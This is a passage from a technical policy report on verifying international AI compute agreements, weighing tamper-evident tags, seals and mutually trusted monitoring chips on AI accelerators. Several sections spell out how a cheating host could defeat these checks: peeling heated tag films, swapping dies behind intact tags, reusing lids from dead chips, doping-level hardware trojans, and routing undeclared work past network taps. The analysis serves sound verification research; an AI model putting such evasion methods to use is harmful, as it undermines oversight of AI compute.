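| Measure | Level | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips and check their identifiers | Building | High, under 1 year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Chip identity based on a key or physical unclonable function | Die or package | High, 1–3 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Tamper-evident chips, including seals and packaging | Package to building | High, 1–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
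| Chips that tampering destroys | Package or enclosure | Medium, 1–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| FlexHEG with secure enclosure | Package, board or server | Medium, 2–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| FlexHEG built into new accelerators | Die or board | 3.7–7.9 years to replace older chips (Petrie and Aarne) |
| Rules on data-centre computation | Building | Not verifiable today, verifiable after 5 years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

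### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

Network taps and the computers that analyse their records both contain processors. Baker and colleagues think rival states could come to trust these devices if the design were simple, open and the same for everyone. The host would scan the finished devices, take apart a random sample, oversee their manufacture and limit what they could transmit. The inspecting party would rely on suppliers it trusts, its own examination of the design, and tamper-evident enclosures.

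To examine a chip, a laboratory would strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the recovered circuit with the agreed design. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. To save time, the laboratory could work on several copies at once and image only the parts that matter for security.

This would be easier for a small monitoring chip than for an accelerator. Accelerator designers are under pressure to put speed before security, and correcting a hardware flaw can mean replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A monitoring chip can be slower and simpler, and its makers can design it for inspection from the start.

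Stripping a chip destroys it, so a laboratory can take apart only a sample, not the chips that stay in service. Confidence in those chips depends on choosing the sample at random and on evidence that nobody has swapped or altered the remaining chips since. Unless guards and cameras provide that evidence, tags and seals must. If the host can defeat them, the laboratory's findings no longer apply to the chips in the data centre.

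Cankaya argues against this whole approach in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Cankaya published it partly to invite correction from specialists. The paper recommends that researchers put much less effort into general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. Cankaya thinks a state should never trust a processor made or assembled abroad, even after inspecting it.

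Researchers have hidden malicious changes in a chip's doping, the small amounts of other elements that control how silicon conducts. Such a change adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged. Cankaya considers it nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also points to nuclear arms control, where researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

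Cankaya's alternative is for each side to trust only its own computer. Network taps record hashes of the traffic in and out of the host's AI servers, and the inspecting party later picks some of those records for checking. At least three computers inside the host's data centre then examine the underlying data. The host, the inspecting party and a third country each trust a different one, and no result leaves the room unless the computers agree. The only parts that both sides must trust are simple ones, such as the splitters that copy light from one optical fibre into several. In the simplest splitters, the glass cores of the fibres are fused together, and an inspector can check them with a microscope.

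Seals play a minor part in this system. Cankaya calls them a helpful layer of defence, but thinks full assurance against a highly capable adversary is unlikely in the near future, if ever. Cameras, sensors or vetted guards would therefore monitor the equipment continuously, and inspectors would check any seals from time to time. Cankaya notes that an attacker can practise on replicas in secret and use only the attacks that work reliably. Johnston's results at Los Alamos support this caution.

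The two positions partly overlap. Baker and colleagues also want cameras and physical security, and suggest running the same calculation on devices from different suppliers to expose a hidden fault. Cankaya accepts random inspections, some of which would establish who made a particular device, which a tag could show.

Cankaya's system also has to deal with substitution, because the inspecting party's computer sits in the host's building for years, even though the inspecting party may have built it at home. Cross-checking limits the damage from a swap, because the substitute's answers would have to agree with those of the other two machines. The computers also seem practical to guard, since they might fill only three server racks. The taps are harder to guard because they are spread around the data centre. A camera could watch them, but the host might tamper with it, so Baker and colleagues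 suggest tamper-evident cameras like the IAEA's. So even a system based on surveillance would probably need some seals.

The evidence favours Cankaya on seals but is less clear on chips. Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that a laboratory can find some malicious analogue circuits by stripping selected parts of a chip. Those circuits differ from changes in doping, so the research doesn't answer Cankaya's objection. However, the objection doesn't show that every inspection of a very simple chip would fail.

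A blind test could help settle whether both sides can trust the same monitoring chips. One team would make a batch of simple monitoring chips and hide changes in some of them, including changes in doping. A second team, with the agreed design and a good laboratory, would try to find the altered chips. A well-funded third team would then spend months trying to open or replace approved chips without disturbing their tags and seals. If the second team found nearly all the changes and the third team kept getting caught, the case for mutually trusted chips would be much stronger. If either part of the test failed, each side would do better to trust only its own computer.

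Cankaya's approach needs testing too. Investigators could plant substitutions in a guarded data centre and see how many the guards and cameras caught. They could also try the same hidden attack on all three computers, because the cross-check fails if every machine has the same weakness. A third test, which Cankaya lists as an open problem, is whether a team could run undeclared work on monitored accelerators and get the results out by a route that avoids the taps.

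### What exists so far

The known proposals describe only what a tag or seal on an AI chip's package should achieve. None specifies a reflective particle tag or any particular seal. A specification would also have to state the material, its position on the package, the reader and the threshold for a match.

There is also no known public test, as of 2026, of a particle tag or treaty seal on the package of an AI accelerator or verification chip. The closest tests, such as COUNTERFOIL's, were on commercial chips and assumed an attacker motivated by profit. Companies or governments may have done more in private. Cankaya points to TamperSec, a hardware security company, and suspects that most work in this field is never published.

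Enclosures have had more attention, but published work on them is also at an early stage. Petrie and Aarne listed a tamper-evident enclosure as the first of four development projects in April 2025. Cankaya's open research questions in 2026 still included tamper-evident enclosures that manufacturers could quickly mass-produce and fit to existing hardware, mainly to stop machines leaking information by radio. Large-scale deployment by 2027 therefore looks unlikely.

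Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms of all kinds. Even at the top of that range, the total is about half what the United States spent on tags for START.

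## Where a chip package differs from a missile or a storage container

Sandia designed the reflective particle tag for the motor of a strategic missile, which sits still in a canister for most of its life. The IAEA puts its seals on containers that may stay shut for years. An accelerator is a few centimetres across, runs hot day and night under a cooler, needs repairs and is made by the thousand. Engineers could probably work around each of these differences, but a much harder problem is that inspectors can't see a chip's circuits without destroying it.

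### Area

Smartt and colleagues assumed a view 15 millimetres square when they estimated the security of their readers. A chip package 5 millimetres square has one ninth of that area, so at the same density it shows one ninth as many particles. Their figure of merit is proportional to the number of particles, so it also falls to one ninth.

The smaller tag would still be unique. If a full-size tag shows 100 bright flakes under each lamp, the small one shows about 11. At the docking reader's precision, the small field has about 139,000 distinguishable positions, which 11 flakes could occupy in roughly 10⁴⁹ ways. But the smaller tag would take much less work to copy. With four lamps, a forger has to place about 44 flakes correctly instead of 400. At one flake an hour, that takes about one working week instead of ten working weeks.

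A small tag also tolerates less damage. A scratch one millimetre wide across the full-size tag destroys about 7 percent of the pattern, but the same scratch across the small tag destroys 20 percent.

Smaller flakes would recover some of the loss. Nine times as many would fit into the same area if they were 27 micrometres across instead of 80, a size within the preferred range in Sandia's patent. But the handheld reader can't resolve anything finer than 12 micrometres, so each flake would be only about two resolvable spots across and its outline would show a third as much detail. The small tag would then be about a third as secure as the full-size one, by Smartt and colleagues' formula.

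Chip packages vary a lot in size. The two memory chips in the main test by Dhanuskodi and colleagues measured 35.6 by 15.2 millimetres and 9.2 by 6.4 millimetres. The larger has barely enough room for a full-size tag without a docking frame. The smaller has about a quarter of the area the tag needs, even if the tag covers the part number.

### Heat

An accelerator's lid has plenty of area, but it can get hotter than the 50°C at which the original resin turns rubbery. In *Cooling Matters*, Latif, Shafique and colleagues (2025) measured the temperatures of Nvidia H100 accelerators under load in two servers. The air-cooled chips ran at 54 to 72°C and the liquid-cooled ones at 41 to 50°C.

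The liquid-cooled result, which looks encouraging, came from a data centre that supplied chilled water at 20°C. The industry is moving to warmer coolant because it saves energy. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, coolant can enter the company's Rubin servers at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. The H100s ran 21 to 30°C hotter than their water, and a chip that much hotter than 45°C coolant would reach 66 to 75°C.

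Other systems run hotter. According to Dell's support notice *PowerEdge*, A100 accelerators in one server may reach 85°C at full load in a warm room, at which point they slow down to prevent damage. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026), two desktop machines peaked at 87 and 88°C. All these readings come from sensors in the chips, and the lid is somewhat cooler because it sits between the silicon and the coolant. Even so, a tag on the lid of a busy accelerator would probably be above 50°C much of the time.

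The tag wouldn't fall off at 71°C. When Merkle and colleagues pulled at films on chips and other surfaces at that temperature, the films gripped slightly better than at room temperature, though the results varied. Smartt and colleagues describe the tag as stable through temperature extremes but give no temperatures.

The bigger risk is that a rubbery film stretches instead of cracking, so a cheating host may be able to peel it off whole. The host wouldn't need a heat gun, because running a demanding calculation on the chip would warm the film from below. Years of heating and cooling could also shift the flakes. Raising one edge of an 80-micrometre flake by only 2.4 micrometres tilts it by 1.7 degrees, which is the docking reader's tolerance. If enough flakes moved that far, a genuine tag would fail.

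Soldering is much hotter, but brief. Nexperia's *Reflow soldering profile* (2025) summarises the industry standard for lead-free solder. Manufacturers qualify packages at 245 to 260°C, depending on size, and use the highest temperature for thin ones. In the recommended process, a chip spends 60 to 150 seconds above 217°C and may go through the oven three times.

Merkle and colleagues' resin lost only 0.6 percent of its weight when heated to 325°C, so it would probably not burn in the soldering oven, but they did not test whether every flake would keep its angle. The natural texture of moulded plastic also needs testing at these temperatures. COUNTERFOIL still matched packages after an hour at 170°C, but Dhanuskodi and colleagues designed it to check chips before soldering. Inspectors could avoid the problem by applying the tag, or photographing the texture, after the chip is on its board.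 They would have to repeat this if a repair shop later put the board back in the oven.

Adhesives that stay hard at high temperatures already exist. In *Adhesive designed for automotive board level reliability*, Deamer (2017) reports that an adhesive made by Zymet stays glassy up to 149°C. Packages bonded to their boards with it survived more than 2,000 cycles between −40 and 125°C. It expands by 15 parts per million per degree, close to copper's 17, whereas an epoxy without filler typically expands by about 60. If a 15-millimetre film of that epoxy on a copper lid warms by 50°C, it expands about 32 micrometres more than the copper, and the film has to absorb the difference by deforming. With Zymet's adhesive, the difference is under 2 micrometres.

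Zymet's product may not make a good tag. Manufacturers usually add mineral powder to reduce an adhesive's expansion, but the powder tends to make the adhesive opaque, and a particle tag needs clear resin. The toughness that helps in a car is also a drawback in a tag, which has to break when someone pries at it. The two-part epoxy that Merkle and colleagues tried might be a compromise, but they tested its strength only at room temperature and −50°C.

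### Access

On most accelerators, the cooler covers the obvious place for a tag. NVIDIA's cold plates sit directly on the processors, and its Rubin servers cool every chip this way.

A tag in that position would also block heat. Frore, a company that makes cold plates, uses a simple equation for the highest temperature a chip will reach, as Tom's Hardware reports:

T(chip) = T(coolant) + Q × R

Q is the chip's power in watts, and R is the total thermal resistance between the silicon and the coolant, in degrees per watt. Petrie and Aarne put the heat from a current accelerator at up to 1,200 watts. If a hard film of resin and flakes holds the cold plate 0.2 millimetres further from a lid 50 millimetres square, R rises by 0.016 degrees per watt, even with good thermal paste (conductivity 5 watts per metre per degree) filling the rest of the gap. At 1,200 watts, the chip then runs about 19°C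 hotter.

No operator would accept a 19°C rise. According to Frore, the power a chip wastes through leakage roughly doubles with every 10°C, so that rise would nearly quadruple it. Future accelerators will leave even less margin. Another Tom's Hardware article puts Nvidia's Rubin Ultra at around 3,000 watts. A tag on the lid would therefore have to go in a shallow recess or on a strip that the cold plate doesn't touch.

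If the cold plate covers the recess, a technician has to stop the server, remove the plate and clean off the thermal paste to read the tag, then put everything back. Suppose this takes four hours for a server with eight accelerators. Reading every tag in a fleet of a million accelerators once a year would then take 500,000 hours of work, or about 250 full-time technicians. The fleet would lose less than 0.05 percent of its computing time, but each reassembly could damage a chip or cause a leak.

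Sampling takes far less time. Opening 230 servers would take about 920 hours, roughly half a working year for one technician. Inspectors couldn't count on opening only 29 servers and reading all eight tags in each, because a host would probably keep its illegal chips together in the same servers. In that case, inspectors would learn little more from reading all eight tags in a server than from reading one.

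Some data centres submerge their servers in a non-conducting fluid instead, which would change the pattern a particle-tag reader records. Light bends as it enters the resin, and it bends less coming from a fluid than from air. With a lamp 40 degrees to one side of the camera, resin with a refractive index of 1.5 and fluid with an index of 1.4, a flake shines at a tilt of about 12.7 degrees when the reader is in air and about 18.4 degrees when it is submerged. The difference is more than three times the docking reader's tolerance, so the submerged reader would record an almost entirely different set of bright spots. Inspectors would have to take the reference images in the same fluid, or lift the server out and clean the tag every time.

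A verification chip is easier to reach because its designers can plan for inspection. If it uses only a watt or two, it may not need a heat sink, and the designers can leave clear space around it on the board for a reader.

### Repair

The host has legitimate reasons to open almost anything an inspector might seal. If 5 percent of accelerators needed work that breaks a seal each year, a fleet of a million would have 50,000 broken seals a year, or about 137 a day. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with explanatory notes, says the IAEA has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Chip inspectors would have to replace more than twice that many every year.

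Frequent legitimate repairs also make tampering easier to hide. If a host breaks 137 seals a day for real repairs, it can easily explain one more broken seal as a repair. Inspectors would need a record of each job, such as camera footage, and the part that the technician removed.

If a fifth of those 50,000 chips are beyond repair, the host also gains 10,000 genuine tags a year that it could try to move to undeclared chips, unless it must hand over the dead chips or destroy them in front of inspectors.

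Putting more chips behind each seal reduces the number of seals needed, but makes it more likely that someone will have to break a given seal to make a repair. Petrie and Aarne raise this problem for secure enclosures. If each accelerator has a 5 percent chance of needing repair in a year, and faults are independent, the chance of at least one repair is 34 percent for a server with eight accelerators and over 97 percent for a rack with 72.

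Spare accelerators would let a sealed system keep working after a few failures. Petrie and Aarne think this would be simpler for Nvidia's NVL72 rack, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than for Google's TPU chips, which connect in a grid. In a grid, one failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

The parties could ban repairs to verification chips. If a chip failed, the host would leave it in place with its tag and seal untouched, and an inspector would replace it with an approved spare.

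### Number

New START let the United States and Russia each deploy up to 700 missiles and bombers. Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC aimed to make more than a million chips a quarter with the packaging technology for the Blackwell generation, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. At that target rate, the factories would package 1,400 chips, equal to the two countries' combined limit, in about three hours.

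Inspectors applying resin tags by hand from bubble packs can't keep up with chip production. If applying a tag and taking its reference images took ten minutes, tagging a million chips a quarter would require more than 300 people working full time. The images would fit on a few hard drives, since twelve four-megapixel pictures of each tag, at one byte per pixel, add up to about 50 terabytes for a million chips.

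A machine in the packaging plant could apply the tags much faster. But inspectors would no longer stir and spread the resin themselves, so they would have to control the resin supply, watch the line and take some finished chips away to check that the tags break as they should.

A flaw in the design would also take a lot of labor to fix across so many tags. If someone found a cheap way to peel the film off intact, every accelerator with that tag would be vulnerable. Replacing the tags on a million installed chips would take at least the 500,000 hours needed to read them.

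### What a matching tag leaves unknown

A container for nuclear material usually has one lid and thick metal walls. If the seal on the lid is intact and the walls are undamaged, the contents are probably still inside. A chip package has thin walls, and an attacker can get in from any side.

An attacker could open an accelerator package by removing the lid, cutting through the lid under the cold plate, or unsoldering the package and cutting into the substrate from below. With the lid off, the attacker could thin the exposed backs of the dies and alter individual circuits with a focused ion beam, an expensive tool that cuts and deposits material at very small scales. An attacker could grind through the epoxy of a moulded chip from the top, bottom or sides.

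Some attacks don't involve opening the package. A verification chip receives data about the data centre through its electrical contacts. If the host puts another device on the board between the chip and its sensor, the genuine chip will process false data. A tag on the package can't reveal this, so inspectors also have to check the board and the wiring.

Inspectors who doubt the seal on a container can weigh the container, measure its radiation or open it. A malicious chip can have the same weight, size and markings as a good one, and differ in only a few of its billions of transistors. Electrical tests can show that a chip gives the right answers during the test, but not that it always will. If a hidden circuit changed the chip's behaviour only when it received one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

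A matching tag therefore shows only that the surface under it is the one inspectors registered. Inspectors still have to assume that nobody replaced or altered the die behind that surface, and before relying on the die they also need evidence that it was sound when they tagged it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted designers and manufacturers among the obstacles to relying on chips' own security features, especially between the United States and China.

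Random selection gives some protection against an untrusted manufacturer. Suppose the parties make a batch of 1,000 verification chips and choose at random which to dissect and which to install, but a dishonest manufacturer has hidden some malicious ones in the batch. To have a 10 percent chance of getting a malicious chip into a particular socket, the manufacturer has to corrupt about 100. Dissecting 22 chips then gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one chip in the batch is malicious, inspectors probably won't dissect it, but it has only a one in 1,000 chance of ending up in a particular socket. This works only if the laboratory can recognise a malicious die, and Cankaya doubts that it can when the change is in the doping.

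### Could a state swap the die?

SHIELD, DNA marking and COUNTERFOIL all depend on dies being hard to swap. That is a reasonable assumption if the adversary needs to make a profit, but companies already move dies between packages as a commercial service. Heale's *Technology Transition Candidate* describes how the US Air Force uses this method to replace military chips that nobody makes any more. A contractor takes the die from an equivalent commercial chip and puts it in a tougher package, such as a ceramic one. The oil industry used the method first, for more than 150,000 parts. For one aircraft radio amplifier, the job took 90 days and cost $10,000, while a redesign would have cost an estimated $2 million. Electronic Specifier's *Force Technologies Ltd and Global Circuit Innovations Inc. announce strategic partnership* describes a similar service, which recovers dies from ordinary plastic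 packages and assembles them into sealed ceramic ones.

These companies do only half of what a cheat would need. They can destroy the old package to get the die out, and the new package doesn't have to look like the old one. A cheat would have to put a different die behind the original tagged surface without disturbing that surface. The most likely way is to grind away the bottom of the package, remove the die and its wires, fit the replacement and mould a new underside. Only the top few tenths of a millimetre of the original package would need to stay intact.

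Heale's examples are also small, older chips with few connections. An accelerator has several dies on thousands of solder bumps, with hardened underfill between them, and swapping a die without ruining the package would be far more difficult. But a host could evade a cap without swapping dies, by gluing the lid from a dead accelerator, with the tag still on it, onto an undeclared one. Removing lids may become routine, since Tom's Hardware reports that some of the largest data-centre operators are considering running GPUs without them to improve cooling.

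It looks unsafe to assume that a state couldn't replace the die behind an intact tag. As of 2026, no known published test shows anyone doing this with a treaty tag, so the resources required are uncertain. But a small moulded verification chip has few connections, and a state could practise on hundreds of spares and would need to succeed only once. Until a well-funded team has tried and failed, the parties to a treaty should assume that a state can replace the die.

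Connecting the die to its package electronically would make the swap harder. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure whose internal electronics measure a random property of its wall, such as the electrical behaviour of a conductive mesh, and calculate the chip's secret key from it. Cutting the wall changes the measurement, so the key is lost. Dhanuskodi and colleagues mention a version for single chips, in which the random property comes from particles scattered in a protective coating.

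With such a coating, a replacement die would not have the right key even if the outside of the package looked perfect. The method needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne point out that generating the key might take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip. An attacker might also read the key from the chip's internal wiring while the key is in use. A die that was malicious from the beginning would still generate its key as normal.

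### Where to put the tag

The best place for a tag depends on which substitution the inspecting party fears most. The tag could go on top of the package, across the joint between the lid and the substrate, or across the gap between the package and the circuit board.

On an accelerator, a tag on top of the lid reveals the least and is also the hardest of the three to read.

A strip across the lid joint would show that someone had lifted the lid. An inspector might be able to read it from the side with the cold plate still on, if other components leave enough room. The strip would be useless on an accelerator without a lid, and lid designs are changing. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* describes building the heat spreaders for very large packages from several simpler parts, which could leave more than one joint to seal. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explores CoWoP (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Platform)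 PCB packaging with next-gen Rubin GR150 GPUs* reports, without confirmation, that Nvidia is looking at a design with neither a lid nor a separate package substrate.

A tag that joins the package to the board shows whether anyone has unsoldered the package. Manufacturers already put adhesive there to protect the solder from shock and vibration. A NASA review covers forms including edge bonds along the sides of a package and stakes at its corners. Factories already have machines to dispense the adhesive, and mixing hematite flakes into a clear version would turn it into a particle tag. Two arms of adhesive at each of the four corners, each arm 5 millimetres long and 2 millimetres wide, would provide about 80 square millimetres in total, roughly a third of the area of a full-size tag. The surface would be curved, so inspectors would need a non-contact reader.

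The adhesive must not shorten the life of the chip. Its stiffness and expansion affect how much strain the solder joints take as the board heats and cools. *Effect of Corner Staking on the Fatigue Life of BGA* (Chen and Osterman, 2017) studies this for packages with a grid of solder balls. Inspectors should also avoid adhesives that technicians can remove cleanly for repairs, because a tag should be hard to remove. Circuitnet describes a study of four commercial edge bonds of this kind on 12-millimetre packages.

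Ordinary repairs would usually leave this tag intact, because data-centre technicians tend to replace the whole accelerator module and send the faulty one away. The tag would break only if a repair shop unsoldered the package, which happens rarely enough that the host could declare it in advance.

For an accelerator, it may be most useful to run the adhesive at each corner from the lid, over the edge of the substrate and down to the board, so that it covers both joints. Someone could still cut a window in the lid under the cold plate and patch it, so inspectors would have to remove a few cold plates at random and examine the lids.

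If the verification chip is small, a better solution is to cover the whole package with a film that extends onto the board. For a chip 5 millimetres square, a film 15 millimetres square would extend 5 millimetres past it on every side and have the full area that Smartt and colleagues assumed. Anyone grinding into the top or sides of the package, or lifting it off the board, then has to go through the pattern.

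The step at the edge of the chip might be about a millimetre high, which is too much for a reader that focuses at a single depth. A reader with seven focus settings, like the one Sandia first planned, might work, or the designers could set the chip into a recess in the board. The film would also trap some heat, but this should matter little for a chip that uses a watt or two.

| Chip and position | What the tag would reveal | How an inspector reads it | What maintenance destroys it |
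|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator, top of lid | A different or damaged lid | With the server off and usually the cooler removed | Replacing the lid, or rough cleaning when changing thermal paste |
| Accelerator, across lid joint | A lifted lid | From the side, with the server open | Removing the lid to improve cooling |
| Accelerator, package to board | An unsoldered package | From the side, with the server open | Unsoldering the package, but not replacing the whole module |
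| Verification chip, top of package | A different or damaged top surface | From above | Very little, if nobody repairs the chip |
| Verification chip, across lid joint | A lifted lid, but only if the designers choose a package with a lid | From above or the side | Opening the package, which normal maintenance never requires |
| Verification chip, film over package and board | Removal of the chip, or entry from the top or sides | From above, at several focus depths | Any repair that involves unsoldering the chip |

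The film leaves one way in, through the back of the board. A host could drill through beneath the chip, reach the underside of the package and repair the hole. A second film on the back would cover that route, or the designers could mount the board against a metal plate and seal the screws. Inspectors would then have to read two patterns, and they would still need to check the cables that carry data to the chip.
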